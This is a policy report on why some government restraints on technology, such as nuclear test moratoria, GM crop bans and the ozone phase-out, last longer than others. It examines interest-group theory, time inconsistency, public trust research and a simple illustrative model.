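# Domestic conditions that let governments sustain costly technological restraint

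## What technological restraint is and what it costs

Technological restraint is a deliberate decision not to develop, test or use a technology, or to do so more slowly, even though someone who could proceed wants to. Governments have made such decisions about weapons, crops, laboratory methods and industrial chemicals, and some have lasted much longer than others. The United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992, but an earlier pause in testing, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began in 1958, lasted only three years. Domestic politics explains part of the difference, because voters, companies and ministries at home bear much of the cost of restraint and can press for an end to it. This report is about whether restraint can last, which is a separate question from whether it is wise.

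### Restraint and its neighbours

Definitions of technological restraint vary. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, defines it strictly in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) as holding back "indefinitely" from developing, or at least deploying, a technology. This excludes pauses, although several of the best-known cases began as pauses. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, covers only cases where an actor could have expected to gain substantially and held back because of harms that would fall on others. This excludes a government that stops nuclear tests to protect its own lead in weapons, even though it has restrained itself.

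Restraint is easy to confuse with failure, in which a project ends because the technology does not work or costs too much. The nuclear-powered aircraft of the Cold War is a borderline case, since Maas attributes its end both to worries about risk, which would make it restraint, and to cost, which alone would make it failure. Maas warns that people tend to classify unclear cases as failures, because they remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they planned but never built. The opposite error is also possible. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases of delay or abandonment, many of which still need analysis, and the list probably includes projects that were dropped only because they were not worth the money.

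Lack of interest differs from restraint. Nobody has to hold back from building a machine that spreads caviar on roads, an example from Grace (2022) in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, because nobody wants one. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, are harder to classify. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but ethical concerns, enforced by review boards, have kept them rare. However, demand for the vaccines was not changing quickly, so Pfizer and Moderna may have had little to gain from a month's head start, and it is not obvious that anyone able to run such a trial badly wanted to.

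Ordinary safety regulation lets an activity go ahead under certain conditions, but it can shade into restraint, as nuclear power shows. Italy banned nuclear power, which is clearly restraint. American regulators never forbade it, but AI Impacts estimates that their oversight raised the cost of building a plant tenfold. Whether that counts as restraint depends on how "deliberate" is interpreted, because the regulators wanted safer plants, while much of the public wanted no plants at all after the Chernobyl disaster.

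### The forms restraint takes

A moratorium is a suspension intended to be temporary or kept open to review. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, by the legal scholars Herzog and Parson (2016), compares twelve moratoria and concludes that anyone designing one must decide its scope, who adopts it, whom it binds, and what will end it. The ending conditions matter most for distinguishing a moratorium from a ban. SRM360, which publishes on proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, points out that a proposed "non-use agreement" on that technology is a ban in practice because it states no conditions for lifting it.

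Some moratoria are voluntary and depend on everyone's compliance. In January 2012, 39 leading influenza researchers paused work on making the H5N1 bird flu virus spread between mammals. The pause was planned for sixty days and lasted about a year. A guideline tied to funding has more force because a scientist who ignores it can lose a grant, but it formally binds only publicly funded work. When the American government suspended its funding for similar virus research in 2014, it could only ask privately funded laboratories to stop as well.

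A statutory ban binds everyone in the country, and lifting it takes another law. In 1990, for instance, Congress barred American firms from mining in Antarctica. A de facto moratorium is a halt that officials produce by withholding approval or action, with no law that orders it. American regulations of 1975, for example, allowed research on human embryos and fetuses only after review by an ethics board. When the board's charter and funding expired in 1980, nobody renewed them, and the research had no route to approval for years, without anyone having to vote against it. A phase-out lowers the permitted amount of something in steps until little or none is left, which gives producers time to adjust.

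Any of these can be unilateral or reciprocal. A state maintains unilateral restraint whatever others do, and reciprocal restraint on condition that others do the same. Governments do not always announce which kind they are practising, and outsiders may find out only when a rival acts. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume nuclear testing, and that President Donald Trump accused Russia and China of having tested already, which they deny. Trump said the United States would test "on an equal basis", which suggests reciprocal restraint. Until then the American moratorium had looked unilateral, since it had continued through several North Korean tests.

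### Who pays, and who notices

Forgone profit is the most visible cost. A seed company without an approval, or a chemical firm facing a phase-out, can calculate its loss and report it to a minister. Lost jobs usually amount to less in the national accounts, but they are concentrated in particular towns, and the people who lose them can vote.

The military advantage lost through restraint is hard to assess. States have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, over half of them American (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). Experts interviewed for Defense News agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up (Losey, *Experts*, 2025). A moratorium may therefore protect the advantage of the country with the most test data as much as it gives one up. A country that has run few tests has more to lose by stopping.

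Consumers pay for technological restraint through higher prices. AI Impacts estimates that replacing American coal power with nuclear power could save tens of billions of dollars a year, but households can't see from their bills that they are missing out on cheaper electricity.

The largest losses from restraint may be benefits that never appear. Grace notes that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows how many of them, or which ones, a vaccine would have saved, so no group of patients could come forward to claim the loss. Restraint can also make the lost benefits harder to see. Builders normally learn to make a thing more cheaply by making more of it, and AI Impacts argues that opposition to nuclear plants from about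 1970 cut that learning short. The plants stayed expensive, which made the lost benefit look small.

Restraint also preserves the option of halting a technology later if it proves too dangerous. In the economic model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), society learns about a technology both by using it and by waiting. Using it is risky if no one can undo the use, while waiting delays benefits that impatient people want sooner. The gain from waiting is politically weak because people who escape a disaster seldom know it, just as people seldom know that a vaccine that never arrived would have helped them.

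The cost to a country can differ greatly from the cost to those with political power. A hypothetical ban might raise prices by 10 euros a year for each of 60 million people and cost one manufacturer 200 million euros a year. The public would lose 600 million euros, three times as much as the company. Yet hardly anyone would lobby over 10 euros, while the company would have reason to spend millions on getting the ban lifted. If the manufacturer were foreign, with no plants or voters in the country, the same ban might last indefinitely.

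One of AI Impacts' case studies is geoengineering to cool the planet, which might bring benefits of 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year for 1 to 10 billion dollars of spending. Still, no one has done it. Across its case studies, the group could not tell whether the temptation facing any actual decision-maker was closer to 10 billion dollars or to 1 trillion. Regulators get blamed if they approve something that goes wrong, but they get little credit if it goes well and are rarely held responsible for rejecting something beneficial. Restraint is therefore often the safer choice for them, however much others lose by it.

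### When restraint counts as sustained

Sustained restraint means restraint still in force after its costs have risen, a rival has proceeded or the government has changed. Duration alone is a poor measure of it, because some promises are easy to keep. In 1991 the parties to the Antarctic Treaty suspended mining on the continent for fifty years. The suspension has cost little because the continent's minerals remain largely unexplored, and it has yet to face a sharp rise in costs. Herzog and Parson doubt that even a stricter version would survive the discovery of a valuable deposit.

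The moratorium on commercial whaling, which took effect in 1986, did face rivals who hunted anyway. Norway resumed commercial hunting in 1993, but the anti-whaling majority on the International Whaling Commission kept the moratorium in force. Elections influenced American limits on embryo research. Congress banned funding in 1985, lifted the ban in 1993 at President Bill Clinton's urging, and suspended funding again after Republicans won control in 1995. Congress renewed that suspension in every annual health budget for the next two decades, under presidents of both parties, making it by far the most durable of these measures.

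Restraint sometimes ends because it has served its purpose. In 2000 the United States and Mexico agreed not to drill along part of their boundary in the Gulf of Mexico, and they lifted the moratorium in 2014, once they had a treaty on sharing the oil and gas. An ending is a collapse only if the reasons for restraint still hold.

### Domestic conditions and the other kinds

Domestic conditions are features of a country that affect whether its government sustains a restraint. Public trust is people's expectation that a particular body, such as a government, a regulator, scientists or companies, will act competently and in their interest. Social insurance is general public protection against loss of income, through unemployment benefit, health cover and pensions. Political stability covers three separate things: the survival of the regime, low turnover of governments, and the durability of a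 policy from one government to the next.

International conditions are chiefly whether other states also hold back and whether anyone can check. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, treats these conditions as nearly decisive. It argues that almost any sustained restraint requires verification, because a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals. The nuclear record only partly fits this view. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, so inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site at short notice, and the available seismic data cannot settle an American allegation that China tested in 2020. Even so, the moratorium on testing has held so far. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty, expects any American attempt to resume testing to meet substantial domestic opposition from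 the public and Congress.

Technical conditions concern the technology itself, above all whether a substitute exists. Herzog and Parson note that laboratory methods for checking old warheads without exploding them have reduced the need for nuclear tests. Maas adds that unilateral restraint has been easier when a technology's payoff was distant and uncertain and it had no profitable uses in the meantime.

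### Four cases

Herzog and Parson document three of the four cases below. The fourth is the phase-out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which an article from Maastricht University (2019) cites as an example of people successfully abandoning a technology.

| Case | Dates | What governments or scientists restrained | Who paid | How it ended or where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratoria | 1958–61; again from the early 1990s | Explosive tests of nuclear weapons | Weapons laboratories and armed forces | The first collapsed; the second was under threat but holding in October 2026 |
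| European restrictions on genetically modified crops | 1999–2004 | New approvals for planting or import | Seed companies and exporting countries | Approvals resumed, but several states kept national bans |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium and guidelines | 1974–75; guidelines from 1976 | Some experiments that combine genes from different sources | Researchers who put off their work | Safety rules replaced the pause, and officials soon relaxed them |
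| Ozone phase-out | From 1987 | Chlorofluorocarbons and related chemicals | Chemical producers and the industries they supplied | Use has fallen steeply; the last stages continue |

The four differ in more than domestic politics. Monitors can detect most nuclear tests from abroad, whereas European governments could refuse a crop without monitoring anyone. The recombinant DNA pause ended within a year, before its costs had much time to build. Four cases are too few to isolate the effect of any single condition, but they allow a rougher test of whether anything at home kept the restraint in place when a rival was moving ahead or no good substitute existed.

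## Why governments find restraint hard to keep

A government that restrains a technology accepts losses now in return for benefits later, and there is a long-standing argument that elected governments do this badly. The argument has three premises: the losses come early and are certain to fall on a few identifiable people; the benefits come late, if at all, and are spread thinly across everyone; and a government cannot bind its successor. The theory behind each premise comes from work on subjects such as tariffs, pensions and inflation, and not all of it applies unchanged to technology.

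### Losers organise before winners do

*Collective action* (2008), a dictionary entry in which the economist Mancur Olson restates his 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*, starts from the point that a shared interest does not give anyone a reason to act on it. Farmers who would gain from a tariff get it whether or not they have paid dues to the organisation lobbying for it, and one farmer's dues will almost never decide the outcome. The incentive to contribute therefore shrinks as the group grows. In an industry of two equal firms, each keeps half of whatever its own lobbying wins, while each member of a group of a million keeps a millionth.

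Small groups can act together if they have time to bargain. Large ones need what Olson calls selective incentives, which reward people who contribute or penalise those who don't. Unions have picket lines and sometimes compulsory membership, and doctors' associations offer insurance and referrals. Consumers and taxpayers mostly have no such incentives, and Olson knew of no major country where most consumers belonged to an organisation that worked mainly for consumers.

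On this theory, a handful of chemical producers will fight a phase-out more effectively than the public will defend it. A union can organise workers against a ban while they have jobs, but once the plant has closed they join the unemployed, who according to Olson are not organised anywhere. Workers' resistance is therefore strongest before the loss, when the government is still deciding.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom recalls that scholars came to call Olson's argument the "zero contribution thesis". Taken literally, it is wrong, because campaigns against nuclear weapons and genetically modified crops drew large numbers of people who would have had the same benefits if they had stayed at home. Olson allows that social pressure works in small groups and in federations of them, which may explain some of this participation. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a company losing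 money every year has a reason to keep lobbying, whereas a movement has to keep finding volunteers.

### Benefits that voters doubt

In *Governing for the Long Term*, Alan Jacobs (2011) compared the history of pensions in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States to study when elected governments accept costs today for larger social gains later, which he calls policy investment. Boston (2014), in *Governing for the Future*, summarises his answer as three conditions. Politicians need some safety from electoral defeat. Political elites must agree that the gains will arrive, which depends partly on whether later politicians could exploit the policy for their own ends. The organised groups that bear the cost must find the investment attractive enough, given their other options.

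In Jacobs's pension cases, an interest group accepted a costly reform when its members would gain in the long run and strong rivals kept it from shifting the cost to others. Where rivals were weak, it tried to shift the cost. By the same logic, an industry facing a ban will first seek an exemption for itself or a rule that hurts only its foreign competitors. It has reason to accept restraint for all only if it can get neither.

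The evidence on elections is mixed. *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism* (Ogami, 2024) reviewed 57 studies of long-term policymaking. Democracies passed fewer climate laws in election years, and ruling parties in 125 countries produced fewer environmental rules in the year before a legislative election. But members of the US House of Representatives were more likely to support environmental measures as an election approached, even those who took substantial money from oil and gas companies. Elections therefore threaten restraint mainly where voters care more about what they must give up than about its aim, and a government can win votes by banning an unpopular technology.

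Voters' impatience also seems to matter less than their doubts. In Jacobs and Matthews's American experiment on pension reform, which Ogami reviews, complexity and distrust of government reduced support more than the delay did.

Restraint is also harder to keep up than these investments because its burden can grow every year as the technology improves and people see others using it. Most of the cost of a dam comes at the start, so a government can easily keep it once it is built.

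Climate policy is a closer parallel, because nobody can direct the benefits of a stable climate to one group of voters. Finnegan (2019), in *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking*, argues that the political fight is therefore mainly about who pays today. Finnegan compared how far government policy had raised the price of carbon-based energy in rich democracies. Policy was stricter in countries with proportional elections and regular bargaining between the state and industry, and those countries put much more of the cost on consumers than on producers. This is roughly what Olson's theory implies, since costs meet less resistance when they are spread thinly across people who do not organise. However, this is a correlation among a few countries that differ in many other ways, and strict policies do not necessarily last.

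### Promises that a later government can break

Governments sometimes abandon a policy they still believe in. The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* how this can happen even when policymakers are far-sighted and agree on their goals. They call a policy consistent if at every stage it is the best choice given what has already happened. A policy can fail this test because people act in advance on what they expect the government to do later.

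Suppose society would be better off if nobody built on a certain flood plain, but once houses stand there, dams are worth their cost. If people knew the government would never build the dams, they would stay away. But they expect it to build them, so they put up houses, and the government then builds the dams. Building them makes sense once the houses are there, but the outcome is worse than if the government had been able to commit in advance to not building them.

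The same point can be put in mathematical form with two periods. Let P₁ and P₂ be the government's policies, x₁ and x₂ what firms and households do in response, and S the welfare that the government wants to maximise. The best choice of P₂, made in advance, satisfies

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂P₂) + ∂S/∂P₂ + (∂x₁/∂P₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The last term, beginning with ∂x₁/∂P₂, is the effect that expecting P₂ has on what people do in the first period. When the second period arrives, x₁ has already happened, so the government drops that term and chooses a different P₂ unless the term is zero. It is zero only if people's early decisions ignored the later policy or did not matter. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics, and the prize committee described time inconsistency as a problem for many policy decisions, including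 those on tax rates.

A government's ability to keep a ban can depend on whether producers expect it to last. If chemical producers expect it to last, they switch to something else, and by the next review the ban costs little to keep. If they expect the government to give in when jobs are at risk, they keep their old plants, and the government then faces the closures that make giving in look sensible.

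Promises of compensation raise the same doubt. Once a factory closes, its owners and former workers have less power to insist on the remaining payments. If they foresee this, they may refuse the offer and fight the closure.

Governments do keep some promises of this kind, such as patents. Once an invention exists, letting everyone copy it would be efficient, but Kydland and Prescott observe that few people would seriously propose abolishing patents for that reason. Future inventors would lose their incentive to invent. A government that lifts a ban on one chemical risks less, because it may never again need that chemical's producers to believe its promises.

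Restraint is also hard to keep when the government changes, because the successor may want something else. Even the most far-sighted leaders "cannot bind their successors", as Boston puts it. Firms can react before policy changes, since a new administration changes their expectations at once. Governments can partly protect restraint by writing it into a statute or treaty, or by giving a say to veto players, the people or bodies whose agreement a later government would need to reverse it.

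A government's inability to bind its successors can also matter less than it seems, because a successor inherits the restraint and usually has to act to end it. Doing nothing may be easier, as it was for the American governments that left embryo research without an ethics board after 1980.

### Restraint that others have to carry out

A ban can remain law and still fail if laboratories, farmers or firms ignore it. Margaret Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, calls compliance quasi-voluntary when the law requires it but people comply out of confidence in the government and a sense of obligation. The government can still compel people, but Levi and Sacks (2007), in *Legitimating Beliefs*, stress that the main use of force is to assure willing taxpayers that others are paying too.

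Levi considers a government trustworthy if it keeps its promises, follows procedures that are fair by the standards of the time, and can and will punish free riders. Legitimacy, in her account, also requires that people accept the justification for the government and its policies. People who think their government is neither trustworthy nor legitimate comply only under coercion. People who think it is trustworthy comply if they believe it will make free riders comply too. People who also think it is legitimate comply without that assurance.

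Her work on military service shows how an old grievance can lead people to resist a new government demand. English-speaking Canadians volunteered in large numbers for the world wars, while French speakers resisted. They believed the federal government had broken its promises on bilingual education, and they feared being given orders in a language some of them did not speak. They also opposed conscription because they believed the constitution allowed it only if Canada itself was invaded.

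The middle group probably matters most for restraint. A laboratory that would willingly respect a pause has reason to break it if it suspects a competitor is working in secret, and the government must then spend more on inspection. This problem is smaller for nuclear tests, which a government can stop by instructing its own weapons establishment, than for experiments that hundreds of laboratories could run. Levi's three-way scheme remains a hypothesis, since she considers it overwhelmingly difficult to test experimentally. The African surveys she and her colleagues used recorded whether people were willing to pay tax but had no data on whether they paid.

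### A simple model

The model below is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. A government keeps a restraint in place as long as

T·B − w(1−s)C − sC > 0

B is the harm that the restraint avoids, and T is the share of that harm the public believes in. C is the cost to the losers, and s is the share of it that the government covers through social insurance or targeted compensation. The losers bear the rest, (1−s)C, and w is their political weight. Taxpayers bear sC, which has a weight of 1 because they are too many to organise. If w is 2, a euro lost by an organised industry hurts the government as much as two euros of tax.

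Let B be 100, C be 40 and w be 2. The restraint is then worth two and a half times what it costs, but it survives in only one of these four cases:

| Belief in the harm (T) | Share compensated (s) | Believed benefit | Weighted loss to losers | Cost to taxpayers | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 80 | 0 | −30 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 40 | 20 | −10 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 80 | 40 | 20 | +20 |

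More trust adds 30 to the balance with or without compensation, and compensation adds 20 at either level of trust, so neither makes the other more effective. Either would suffice alone if the government could increase it enough. Without compensation, trust (T) has to exceed 0.8. If T is 0.5, the government has to compensate for more than three quarters of the loss.

Compensation helps only because w is greater than 1, so it moves a cost from people whose losses count double to people whose losses count once. If the losers were unorganised, with a weight below 1, paying them would make the restraint harder to keep, however fair the payment was. In the model, governments therefore have a reason to compensate organised industries before isolated workers. Further organisation can also undo a settlement. If w rises from 2 to 3, the balance in the last row falls from +20 to zero.

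A firm that loses from a restraint decides whether to adapt partly by how long it expects the restraint to last. Suppose the firm loses 10 a year under the restraint but can end the loss by paying 30 once to convert to a substitute. If a restraint in force this year has a chance q of still being in force next year, its expected life is 1/(1−q) years, counting this one. At q = 0.5 the expected life is two years, so waiting costs the firm 20 and it does not convert. At q = 0.8 the expected life is five years, so waiting costs 50 and it converts. The firm converts if the expected life is more than three years, or somewhat longer if it has to borrow the money.

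Conversion then lowers C in the first formula. If enough firms convert to cut C from 40 to 20, the restraint survives at T = 0.5 without compensation, because the balance becomes 50 − 40 = +10. Firms that have paid to convert may even oppose a return to the old product. But if firms expect the restraint to collapse, they wait and lobby, and C stays high. The same technology and costs can thus lead to either outcome, depending on what firms expect, as in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example. France announced in 2017 that it would ban petrol and diesel cars by 2040, which gave carmakers a reason to invest in electric ones. Ogami notes that the effect of such signals depends largely on their credibility.

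A high q does much less where no substitute exists, because firms have nothing to convert to. Political stability may also strengthen the opposition, raising w as well as q. Olson argues that organising takes so long that many lobbies arise only in societies that have been stable for a long time.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats the government as a single decision-maker weighing one set of gains and losses, but a ministry, a court or a coalition partner may decide alone. It also counts only losers who know they have lost, which excludes people such as the patients a strep A vaccine might have saved. It therefore understates the losses from some restraints.

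The feared harm may also be smaller than people think, or not real. Suppose the public believes a restraint avoids a harm of 80 when the true figure is 30. With half the losses compensated, the balance is again +20 and the government keeps the restraint, although the country loses 40 to avoid a harm of 30. High public trust in a mistaken regulator would produce this result. Features that make restraint more durable, such as statutes and veto players, also make it harder to drop when new evidence shows that the danger was exaggerated.

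The other large omission is rival states. If a rival goes ahead, half the harm might occur anyway, which would cut B to 50. With T at 0.8 and half the losses compensated, the balance would still be 40 − 60 = −20, and those losses might grow if the rival took the losers' markets. How much this matters depends on the technology. A country that bans the planting of a crop largely protects its own fields whatever distant countries do, so its B changes little, but a country that stops testing weapons benefits much less if its adversaries carry on.

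## What public trust does for costly policies

The model in the previous section reduced public belief in a harm to a single number, but people who cannot judge a chemical or a crop for themselves rely on ministers, regulators, scientists or companies, and they often trust some more than others. Most research on how this trust affects costly policies concerns climate policy and public investment, so it applies to technological restraint only by analogy.

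### Whom people trust, and with what

Trust in government is largely a belief that ministers will keep their promises and spend money well. People who trust a regulator believe it can test a product properly and will refuse one that fails. People who trust scientists expect them to report dangers honestly, including those of their own work, and people who trust a company expect it to admit a harm even if it loses sales.

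These kinds of trust can have opposite effects. Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues pooled 67 studies in *Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2023) and found that the effects of trust depended on which institution people trusted. In *Does Political Trust Matter?* (2024), Daniel Devine notes that in the United States, trust in President Trump was associated with opposition to vaccination and belief in conspiracy theories, whereas trust in core political institutions had the opposite association.

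People may also trust an institution in only one respect. In *Political trust and public support for climate policy in Europe* (2024), the sociologist Malcolm Fairbrother separates politicians' competence from their integrity. A regulator could likewise seem honest but unable to understand a new technology. Devine notes that some scholars also separate distrust, a settled view that an institution is untrustworthy, from mistrust, which people revise as they watch what the institution does. A mistrustful public might accept a good inspection record, but a distrustful one might assume it was falsified.

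Fear of a harm does not guarantee support for a policy against it. Umeå University's *Political distrust a major barrier to climate action* describes a study of 23 European countries by Fairbrother and two colleagues, based on European Social Survey data. Three-quarters of Europeans believed in climate change and its dangers, but only about a third supported higher taxes on fossil fuels. People in high-trust countries such as Sweden were more open to these taxes. In Poland and Spain, where trust was low, even people who believed in climate change did not support the taxes.

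Trust in scientists and support for a policy can also change independently. In the experiment reported in *The impact of politicized and costly climate policies on trust*, linking a climate policy to a political party, whichever party it was, reduced people's trust in scientific information about the climate but did not change their support for the policy. A higher cost reduced support, while trust in the information stayed about the same.

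### Distrust at the start, trust later on

Distrust of companies and regulators can lead to restrictions. People who think a company hides bad test results, or that the regulator cannot detect them, have reason to demand a ban even if the danger is uncertain. But once the ban is in place, they depend on the government to stop others from cheating, and it may have to explain why prices have risen. If new evidence shows that the product is safe, the government also has to persuade the public to accept it again, and people who did not believe the regulator when it wanted to approve the product have little reason to believe it now.

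A restraint can last because the public trusts the government enough to accept the burden, or because it distrusts officials too much to let them lift the ban. The two cases look the same from outside in a quiet year. The difference should show when the burden becomes obvious, because distrustful people have less reason to keep accepting it, or when the evidence of danger weakens, because trusting people will let officials relax the ban.

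### Trust matters most when people can see the cost

Fairbrother, Johansson Sevä and Kulin (2025) ran the best test of how trust and cost interact, a survey experiment reported in *How do Europeans want to fight climate change?* In mid-2021 they asked 6,119 people in Sweden, Spain, Germany and Poland about 16 policies, including taxes, bans, regulations and subsidies. Each person read one randomly chosen version of each policy, and some versions mentioned a cost or implied a higher one. They measured political trust with nine questions about politicians' honesty and competence.

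Average support for the costlier versions was about a third of a point lower on a scale from 0 to 6. People with high political trust supported them almost as much as the other versions, while support among people with low trust fell clearly. Trust made little difference when the wording did not mention cost. This pattern appeared in all four countries. However, the overall gap in support between trusting and distrusting people was modest, and trust had no significant effect of its own in Spain and Poland.

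For a ban, this implies that early support predicts later support poorly. A government that announces a ban without mentioning prices can win over distrustful voters as well as trusting ones, but the distrustful voters are likely to withdraw their support first when the affected industry publicises the cost. Fairbrother and colleagues similarly argue that opinion surveys often leave out the costs of the policies they cover, and so overstate the support that would remain in a real debate.

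Fairbrother says in Uppsala University's *Trust more important than cost in climate policy* (2025) that people with low political trust are more likely to overestimate what climate policies cost. This is an inference, because the survey did not ask anyone to estimate a cost. If it is right, distrust does more damage than the earlier model allowed. In that model's most favourable case, the cost was 40 and the balance was +20. If distrust made the cost look like 60 to both losers and taxpayers, the losers' weighted loss would rise from 40 to 60 and the taxpayers' share from 20 to 30. The balance would fall by 30, to −10, with no change in the danger or the real cost.

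Only one of the survey's 16 proposals would have loosened an existing protection, by allowing more economic activity in nature reserves. People with high trust were more open to it than people with low trust, which fits the idea that trust helps governments undo restraint as well as keep it. However, the question did not mention any new evidence that the reserves needed less protection, so it does not test whether trusting people respond to such evidence.

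### Promises that take decades to keep

Restraint often requires people to make sacrifices now for safety much later. In *Does Timing Matter?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2008) tested how Americans react to this kind of trade-off by giving 1,067 adults a short brief on Social Security, the public pension system. The brief described a small tax rise and benefit cut now that would prevent much larger ones later. They randomly varied whether the larger ones would otherwise come in 5, 10 or 40 years.

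On a scale from 0 to 1, support was 0.10 lower when the benefit was 40 years away than when it was 5 years away. The delay lowered willingness to pay by 18.4 points out of 100 among people who thought the government wasted a lot of tax money, but made no detectable difference among those who thought it wasted less. Other kinds of political trust, such as whether people thought officials were crooked, did not change the effect of delay.

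This contrast is less secure than it looks. It comes from one of three questions about support, and only from people who had not read that experts expected the plan to work. On the combined measure of support, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Almost everyone in the "high-trust" group also thought the government wasted some of their money, and only 19 respondents thought it wasted very little. The published version, *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), which drew on a second wave of the survey, traces most of the discounting to uncertainty about whether the policy would work and whether politicians would stick to it. Jacobs and Matthews found little evidence of simple impatience.

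If that is right, a government that wants to sustain a restraint has to convince voters that the restraint will last until the benefit arrives, but it does not have to make them more patient. In the earlier example, whether the chemical producers switched to a substitute depended on the same belief.

### Which institutions people believe

People's trust in government changes slowly, but a government can choose which body runs a policy. Jacobs and Matthews (2015), in *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods*, describe three further experiments with representative samples of American adults. In one, they proposed raising the petrol tax by a few cents to repair roads and bridges, and randomly varied who would manage the money. Support was one-third higher when local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers, a military body that builds public works, would manage it than when Congress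 would. Among conservatives, naming local governments instead of Congress doubled support.

The study also tested rules for handling the tax revenue. Placing it in a separate fund for a stated purpose raised people's willingness to pay, but handing budget decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials did little to reassure them. The second result counts against the common proposal to protect long-term policies by moving them out of politicians' reach. Doing so may still make a policy harder to reverse, but it does not necessarily make the public more willing to pay for it.

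A ban raises no money, so it has no direct equivalent of the separate fund. The closest equivalent might be a published rule on what evidence would end the ban, since this too limits what officials can do with the power they have taken. None of the experiments tested such a rule.

### An experiment that found little

In *Political Trust and Climate Policy Choice*, Devine, Stoker and Jennings (2023) found little evidence that trust makes people more tolerant of cost and uncertainty, contrary to their expectations. They showed 1,558 Germans pairs of climate proposals that differed in features such as tax, effect on the economy, complexity and public support, and asked them to choose one from each pair. People who trusted the government and people who did not made very similar choices.

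Direct price rises were a partial exception. Low-trust respondents chose proposals that would raise the price of carbon-intensive goods 43% of the time, compared with 48% for high-trust respondents. Trusting people were also less willing to leave higher costs to future generations.

Devine and colleagues suggest that people use trust as a shortcut when they know little, and that the detailed proposals in their experiment made the shortcut unnecessary. Trust in scientists may also matter more than trust in government, at least in Germany, where people's views on the type of tax differed more by trust in scientists. Another possible explanation is that respondents had to choose one of the two proposals and could not reject both. The experiment therefore shows which climate policy people prefer if they must have one, but not whether distrustful people would have preferred none. Whether a restraint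 survives depends on that choice between having a policy and having none.

Across the wider literature, political trust has small effects. Devine combined 329 estimates from 61 studies, with more than 3.6 million observations, and found weak to moderate relationships between trust and most outcomes, including policy preferences and compliance. The correlation with views on immigration policy, for example, was 0.09, which would account for less than 1% of the variation in those views. Small effects can still decide a close vote, but trust alone is unlikely to explain why one restraint lasted for decades and another for months.

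### Does trust produce lasting policy, or the reverse?

Trust is also associated with what governments do. *Perceptions of Corruption, Political Distrust, and the Weakening of Climate Policy* (Rafaty 2018) found that democracies whose citizens see them as less corrupt have stricter climate policies. For policies that do not work through prices, a category that would include bans, moving from "mildly corrupt" to "very clean" corresponded to the difference between Greece and Sweden. Price-based policies were also laxer where people perceived more corruption, but the size of the energy-intensive industries facing foreign competition mattered as well. Those industries won tax exemptions and free emission allowances even in the greenest high-trust democracies, so public trust evidently does not prevent special treatment for organised groups that a policy would hurt.

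Public trust may affect how strong costly policies are. Dincer and Fredriksson, in *Does Trust Matter?*, found that the level of trust in American states changes how corruption affects the strictness of environmental policy. They argue that trust alters the relative strength of industry and environmental lobbies.

This evidence does not settle whether trust or policy comes first. A competent government might earn trust and also keep its policies, without the trust helping to sustain them. Levi's account of trustworthy government, in which people trust governments that keep promises, is consistent with this. Devine reports studies in which people's trust and their views of policy influenced each other. About 77% of the data in Devine's meta-analysis comes from studies that surveyed people only once, which makes it very hard to tell which influenced the other. Jacobs and Matthews's petrol tax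 experiment provides better evidence because they assigned the institution at random, but people may have preferred the Army Corps partly for its engineering skill.

In Poland, where the government was resisting European climate policy in 2021, people who trusted politicians were less supportive of some climate measures. Supporters of the main governing party also trusted politicians more than other Poles did. Trust therefore seems to help a government do whatever it has decided to do, including ending a restraint. An election can also change who trusts politicians, so a restraint that depended on voters' confidence in one party may lose that support when the party loses office.

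### Support is not survival

These survey experiments measured what people said on one occasion, with nothing at stake for them, and none followed a policy after its adoption. A restraint can also outlast majority support if nobody with the power to end it cares enough to act. Visible costs have turned voters against some policies. Fairbrother and colleagues cite the *gilets jaunes* protests in France against a fuel tax, and an Australian government that won office after campaigning to repeal a carbon tax. The French protesters did not generally reject climate science, but neither case shows how much of the opposition came from distrust and how much from the price.

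Results about taxes may not carry over to bans either. A tax gives politicians money they could waste, and in the pension experiment, the only kind of trust that mattered for delay was trust that they would not waste it. A ban raises no money and requires different kinds of trust, because people must believe that the danger is real and that others will obey.

In the four-country survey, protecting nature reserves, where economic activity is forbidden, was the most popular of the 16 policies, and banning cars that run on fossil fuels was the second least popular. Mentioning the cost of the car ban didn't change its support, perhaps because people were thinking about inconvenience. People probably care more about what a ban would take away from them than about the fact that it is a ban.

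### What the historical cases can test

Distrust may be able to sustain a restraint whose cost few people notice. If so, European restrictions on genetically modified crops, including national bans, should have survived regulators' declarations that the crops were safe, and should have lasted as long in low-trust countries as in high-trust ones. Many years of Eurobarometer surveys on attitudes to genetically modified food allow a rough check.

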